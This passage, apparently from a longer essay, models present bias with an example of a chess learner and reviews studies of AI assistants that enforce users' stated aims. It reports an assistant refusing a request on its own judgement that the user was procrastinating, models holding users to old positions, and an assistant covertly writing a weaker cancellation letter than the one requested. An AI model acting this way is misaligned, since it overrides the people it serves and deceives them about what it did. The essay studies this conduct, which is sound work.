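Suppose a practice session takes Ruth 6 units of effort tonight and brings her 10 units of benefit later. As before, β is 0.7 and δ is 1. Tonight she values the later benefit at 0.7 × 10 = 7, which is more than the 6 units of effort, so she practises.

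Now suppose her assistant becomes such good company that chatting with it tonight is worth 2 more to her than what she used to do instead of practising. Practising means giving this up, which raises the session's total downside to 8. She weighs 7 against 8 and skips it. But on Monday she still plans to practise on Tuesday, because the benefit of 10 is greater than the downside of 8. A researcher who asked about her plans would find no sign that the assistant had affected her.

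Suppose the assistant also makes practice easier by setting up the positions and choosing puzzles at her level. If this halves the effort to 3, the session's total burden is 3 + 2 = 5, and she practises again.

| | Benefit, weighted by β | Effort plus pleasure given up | Does she practise? | Long-run value of her evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 7 | 6 | Yes | 4 |
| AI offers a pleasure worth 2 | 7 | 8 | No | 2 |
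| AI offers the pleasure and halves the effort | 7 | 5 | Yes | 7 |

In general, if the AI adds t units of immediate pleasure and saves s units of effort, she practises when

β × benefit > effort − s + t.

Before the AI, the left side exceeded the right by 1, so the AI stops her only if the pleasure it adds exceeds the effort it saves by more than 1. For someone with a β of 0.87, the margin is 2.7, and an AI that added 2 in pleasure would not stop her even if it saved her no effort.

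An AI can also help people carry out plans that were failing without it. Ruth used to skip a session with a benefit of 8 because she discounted that benefit to 5.6, less than the 6 units of effort the session took. An assistant that reduced the effort to 5 and offered no new temptation would get her to do it.

The example has so far assumed that saving Ruth effort doesn't reduce the benefit of practice. That is reasonable when the assistant sets up the chessboard, but not when it thinks about the position for her. Suppose the assistant offers no entertainment and halves her effort by doing half of the thinking, so that the benefit falls from 10 to 5. She weighs a discounted benefit of 3.5 against an effort of 3 and practises every evening. Her attendance would look perfect, but each session would leave her 2 units better off instead of 4.

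Nobody seems to have measured the added temptation and the saved effort in the same people, so the model can't yet produce a forecast for any real assistant. Supervised experiments probably understate the temptation. *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026) tested a system that decides when learners may use AI. One participant, who had no AI, said they might have used it in another setting, "like if I was alone in my room", with a deadline close. More capable AI models won't settle whether the temptation outweighs the saved effort, since they are likely to be more enjoyable to talk to as well as more helpful.

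### Tasks that an AI can finish

The model predicts the best results for tasks that an AI can do from start to finish. Ruth never got around to cancelling her $2.50-a-day chess course, which would have taken $10 of effort. If an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, reduced that effort to $1, she would cancel at once, because waiting a day would count for 0.7 × (1 + 2.50) = $2.45, more than the $1 of cancelling now. An agent could also raise her pension contributions on Sunday afternoon, while she still meant to save more, so that she would have nothing left to do or resist on Tuesday.

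The most serious objection to extrapolating from the record is that much of it describes people who had to form a plan and then carry it out themselves, whereas an agent can carry it out for them. If anxiety about money keeps people from enrolling in savings plans, as Bhargava and Conell-Price suggest, an agent might also spare them from looking at the figures.

But an agent that makes a plan easy to carry out can make it just as easy to undo. Doing a task early protects Ruth only if the task is harder to reverse than it was to do. Some of the gain from automatic enrolment disappeared once employees could cash out their savings. If Ruth can withdraw her savings with one sentence to the agent, she will face the temptation every evening she wants to spend the money.

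No agent can exercise for Ruth or learn chess for her. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, found that people make a similar distinction. They asked 289 American adults about nine hypothetical tasks each, drawn from a list of 45. People were more willing to delegate communication and travel tasks than those involving physical or mental health. When they feared that automating a task would take away some personal fulfilment, they wanted less of it automated. Many were happy for an AI to do much of the work as long as they made the final decision.

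So people may not knowingly hand over the things they want to be good at. But the survey asked about imaginary tasks at a calm moment, and Ruth would also have said on a Sunday that she wanted to find her own moves.

### Assistants that act on an aim stated beforehand

When a task needs the person's own effort, she could at least tell the AI her aim in advance. *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a computer program called Intent Assistant that works this way. The user types what she intends to do, and may get a question or two from a language model to make it more precise. The program then checks the screen every two seconds and scores how far her activity departs from the stated intention. If she drifts, it shows a polite notification, which she can dismiss or mark as mistaken.

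The program judges each activity by what the user said she would do, rather than by a fixed list of good and bad websites. A lecture on YouTube counts as work if she said she would study, and a work message counts as a distraction if she said she would rest. This avoids one problem with older blocking tools. One student told the researchers about having to disable such a tool to watch English lessons, and then getting distracted.

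A three-week trial with 22 participants compared the assistant with a plain reminder of the participant's stated intention and with a program that only recorded activity. Participants spent an estimated 10.4% of their time off task with the assistant and 16.6% with the reminder, a difference of just under four minutes per hour. They also rated their activity as closer to what they had intended when they used the assistant (4.44 against 4.23).

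These gains are modest, and a language model estimated the time off task. Its estimates correlated only weakly with people's own ratings (−0.20, where −1 would be perfect agreement). People didn't rate the assistant as significantly better than the reminder at supporting what they meant to do, and they found it more disruptive. One person turned it off when making payments, for privacy. Nearly two-thirds said they would use it if it were released, but only about a quarter were willing to pay for it. People similarly accept free commitment devices but seldom buy them.

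People in the trial also stated their intention when they sat down to work, so the assistant had to protect it for only an hour or so. Ruth's intention has to last from Sunday to Tuesday, and someone who never starts a session gets no notifications. Even so, the results count against a simple version of the pessimistic reply, because the software acted on what people had said they wanted when their behaviour departed from it.

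A chatbot that has been told a user's goal may still abandon it when the user argues. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) wrote 250 scenarios in which a long-term goal conflicts with an immediate preference. In one, the user wants to avoid injury but prefers extreme workouts. One copy of a language model defended the goal while another, playing the user, pushed back for ten rounds. After each round, a third model judged whether the first still supported the goal.

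The defender moved towards the immediate preference, and the estimated odds that it had done so rose by about 40% with each round. It gave way more often when the simulated user appealed to personal experience, but simply giving it a profile of the user made no difference.

Kelley and Riedl used only one model for these long exchanges, and real people may argue less persistently than a program told to disagree. The defender was also allowed to reconsider, and sometimes it should have, since a user can have good reasons for dropping a goal. But the result suggests that Ruth could talk her assistant out of the ten-minute rule using the same excuses she uses on herself. Knowing the user doesn't always make a model more compliant, though. In a separate test with single requests for personal advice, most of the nine models were more likely to challenge a user's framing of a problem when they had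 a profile of her.

People may also find it hard to describe what they want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 267 people made 13 choices between lotteries and wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them. They then made 13 new choices. An AI that had seen only their earlier choices predicted 74% of the new ones, compared with 71% for an AI that had only their instructions. Two earlier choices were enough to predict as well as the instructions did. When an AI wrote the instructions instead, they worked about as well as the full set of choices, so the problem was how people expressed what they wanted.

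This result is weaker support for revealed preference than it looks, because Ellis and Huang measured success by whether the AI predicted what people chose. By that standard, the best assistant for Ruth would be the one that predicted she would ask for the answer. The experiment also used lotteries, which involve little conflict between what people want on Sunday and what they do on Tuesday, so it is better evidence about communication than about aspirations.

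People might write better instructions if they were asked better questions. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) draws on consumer research in which people gave more stable answers after considering trade-offs, and uses a chatbot's questions to prompt similar reflection. Ruth's "I want to be good at chess" would be more useful if a chatbot asked her how many evenings she would give up for it.

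### Who may overrule today's request

If an assistant holds Ruth to the aim she set on Sunday, it has to refuse her something she wants on Tuesday. *Positive Alignment* (2026) raises the questions of when an AI may resist what a person wants now for the sake of her longer-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing. People disagree about this in practice. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found controversy over how strict an AI's guardrails should be. In Anthropic's interviews, 11.7% worried that AI was too restricted and 10.8% that it was too agreeable.

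*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes treating a chatbot as a fiduciary, someone with a duty to act in another person's best interests, such as a trustee. Under this proposal, the chatbot would give advice but leave the decision to the user, because a fiduciary isn't a moral authority. It therefore wouldn't refuse to discuss the best vape just because vaping is unhealthy. This approach works well for vaping but wouldn't do much for Ruth, who already knows, as the chess players did, that asking for the move slows her progress. Hearing it again is unlikely to stop her.

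A user's own earlier instruction gives an assistant better authority to refuse a request than its opinion of what is good for her. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) contrasts two cases that users reported publicly. A programmer who wanted to learn told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for complete code, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted. In the other case, someone asked for one last picture after several "final" attempts, and the assistant refused because it had concluded that the person was procrastinating. Both refusals may have been good for the user, but only the programmer had told the assistant in advance to refuse.

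Yang also tested how assistants handle a change of mind. In one test, a simulated executive discussed an employee's removal with each of six models for ten rounds, then asked for a letter that went against the view they had settled on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in 4 of 45 attempts, while GPT-5.5 did so in all 45. Without the earlier conversation, all five models that Yang could retest, including Claude, wrote the letter every time. So assistants can hold people to old positions without being told to, as well as give up on people's goals too easily.

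An assistant that secretly resists a request may be worse than one that openly refuses. In Yang's experiment with 360 people, participants helped to promote an imaginary investment, then decided to withdraw and asked an assistant for a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment. Three-quarters sent it, including 11 people who said at the end that they wanted to cancel. When the assistant objected openly, fewer people sent a letter, but the letters they sent did what they had decided. No real money was at stake in the scripted scenario, which may have made people careless. Still, an assistant that gave Ruth a weaker hint while calling it the full answer would be deceiving her, even if she learned more.

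### Taking back an earlier instruction

If Ruth can cancel her ten-minute rule on the spot, she will cancel it on the evenings when she most needs it, but if she can never cancel it, she will be stuck with it after she has lost interest in chess. One solution is to have cancellations take effect the next day.

The model shows why this might work. The delay keeps Ruth from cancelling in a momentary lapse but lets her cancel after a lasting change of mind. On Tuesday evening, with the entertaining assistant available and no effort saved, she would like to escape that night's session. But a cancellation would apply only from Wednesday, and she values Wednesday's session at 0.7 × (10 − 8) = 1.4, so she keeps the rule. If she has stopped caring about chess and the benefit has fallen to 7, she values Wednesday's session at 0.7 × (7 − 8) = −0.7, so she cancels.

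Ruth would still need a way out on an evening when she was ill, and she might abuse it. The delay also favours choices made in advance, and critics of the long-run self will question whether those choices deserve priority. Their objection is somewhat weaker here because Ruth chose the delay and can end it by waiting a day, but she made that choice on a Sunday, ahead of the evenings it would affect.

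Instructions can also go out of date. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that people's higher-level goals can change over months as their personalities and circumstances change, while most methods for training and evaluating language models assume fixed preferences. A rule that expired every three months unless Ruth renewed it would reduce this risk. The assistant could ask about renewal at a quiet time, not in the middle of a puzzle.

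Kanwal and Tran suggest judging an AI's influence partly by whether people endorse, on reflection, how their preferences have changed. That works badly if the AI has also shaped the reflection, so they also want protection against manipulation. An assistant that tries to work out people's aims without asking has a similar problem. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which describes a system that infers motives from what people do, warns that AI often presents subjective judgements in an authoritative tone. It suggests letting users edit what the system proposes. If the assistant told Ruth, "You seem to want to win more than to learn", she could at least correct it.

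Ruth can still open a different app. A strict assistant protects her only as long as she prefers it to the more obliging ones on her phone, and she may be choosing between them at nine in the evening.

### How far the record can be stretched

Results varied widely between people, as they did in the social media trial. Ellis and Huang found that about half of their participants conveyed their preferences better through choices, a quarter through instructions and a quarter equally well through both. When people had to choose which AI would act for them, they did no better than chance at picking the more accurate one. So people who are offered a choice of assistants may not find the one that suits them.

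People's reasons for using AI may matter as much as their self-control. Among the tradespeople Anthropic interviewed, 45% described learning something with AI's help, and 4% had seen it weaken anyone's thinking. Teachers were at least two and a half times as likely as the average respondent to have seen such harm. Anthropic suggests that AI helps most when people learn by choice. But teachers also spend their days watching other people learn, so they have more chances to notice failures. Still, the pattern fits the model, since people find studying less of an effort when they do it for its own sake.

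Most of the trials lasted hours or weeks. The effects can grow as habits form, as the rising use of the chess button suggests. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study in which cancer specialists became more productive with AI at first but gradually lost expertise. The effects may also shrink if people learn from experience or developers fix the worst problems. Nobody has studied people who used an assistant as capable as the current ones for ten years, and assistants will change many times before anyone can.

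AI might also make some aims pointless. If it made everyone rich, Ruth would have little reason to save, and not saving would no longer count as a failure. In the model, she stops planning a session once the effort outweighs the benefit, so she has no plan that present bias could keep her from following. Much of the evidence on saving would be of little use for predicting behavior in such a world.

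In a world of plenty, the evidence on other aims would still apply. Computers have played better chess than any human for decades, and people still want to play well. People also still need to exercise to get fit, even though machines can lift more than they can. With more free time and less pressure from employers and bills, more of people's lives might depend on what they felt like doing at the time. Someone who stops saving now because she expects plenty will be in trouble if it arrives late.

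### Predictions that could turn out wrong

The evidence supports different forecasts under different conditions:

1. *If an agent can complete a task and the benefit doesn't depend on the person's own effort, people will carry out more of their plans.* They will cancel more unwanted subscriptions and save more. A randomised trial would refute this if people with such an agent had no more savings after several years, counting withdrawals, than people without one.

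2. *If the effort produces the benefit and the AI gives complete answers on request, people who want a skill will learn less than they would with an AI that gives hints.* This would be wrong if learners who had said at the start that they wanted the skill did equally well with both after six months, when tested without help.

3. *If an AI makes leisure more enjoyable without making people's plans easier, they will go on making the same plans and carry out fewer of them.* If people instead lowered their plans to match what they did, their aims would have changed, and present bias would be the wrong explanation. If they kept to their plans as well as before, the added temptation would be too small to matter.

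4. *If an assistant acts on stated aims but lets people override it immediately, it will help for a few weeks and then lose much of its effect.* A year-long trial would refute this if people still kept to their aims more often than a comparison group at the end, by some measure other than the assistant's own judgement.

5. *If people have to wait a day to cancel an instruction, they will cancel far fewer than people who can do so at once, and will be no less satisfied with the rule months later.* If both groups cancelled equally often, most cancellations would be real changes of mind, and an assistant that did what Ruth asked on Tuesday would be right to ignore what she said on Sunday.
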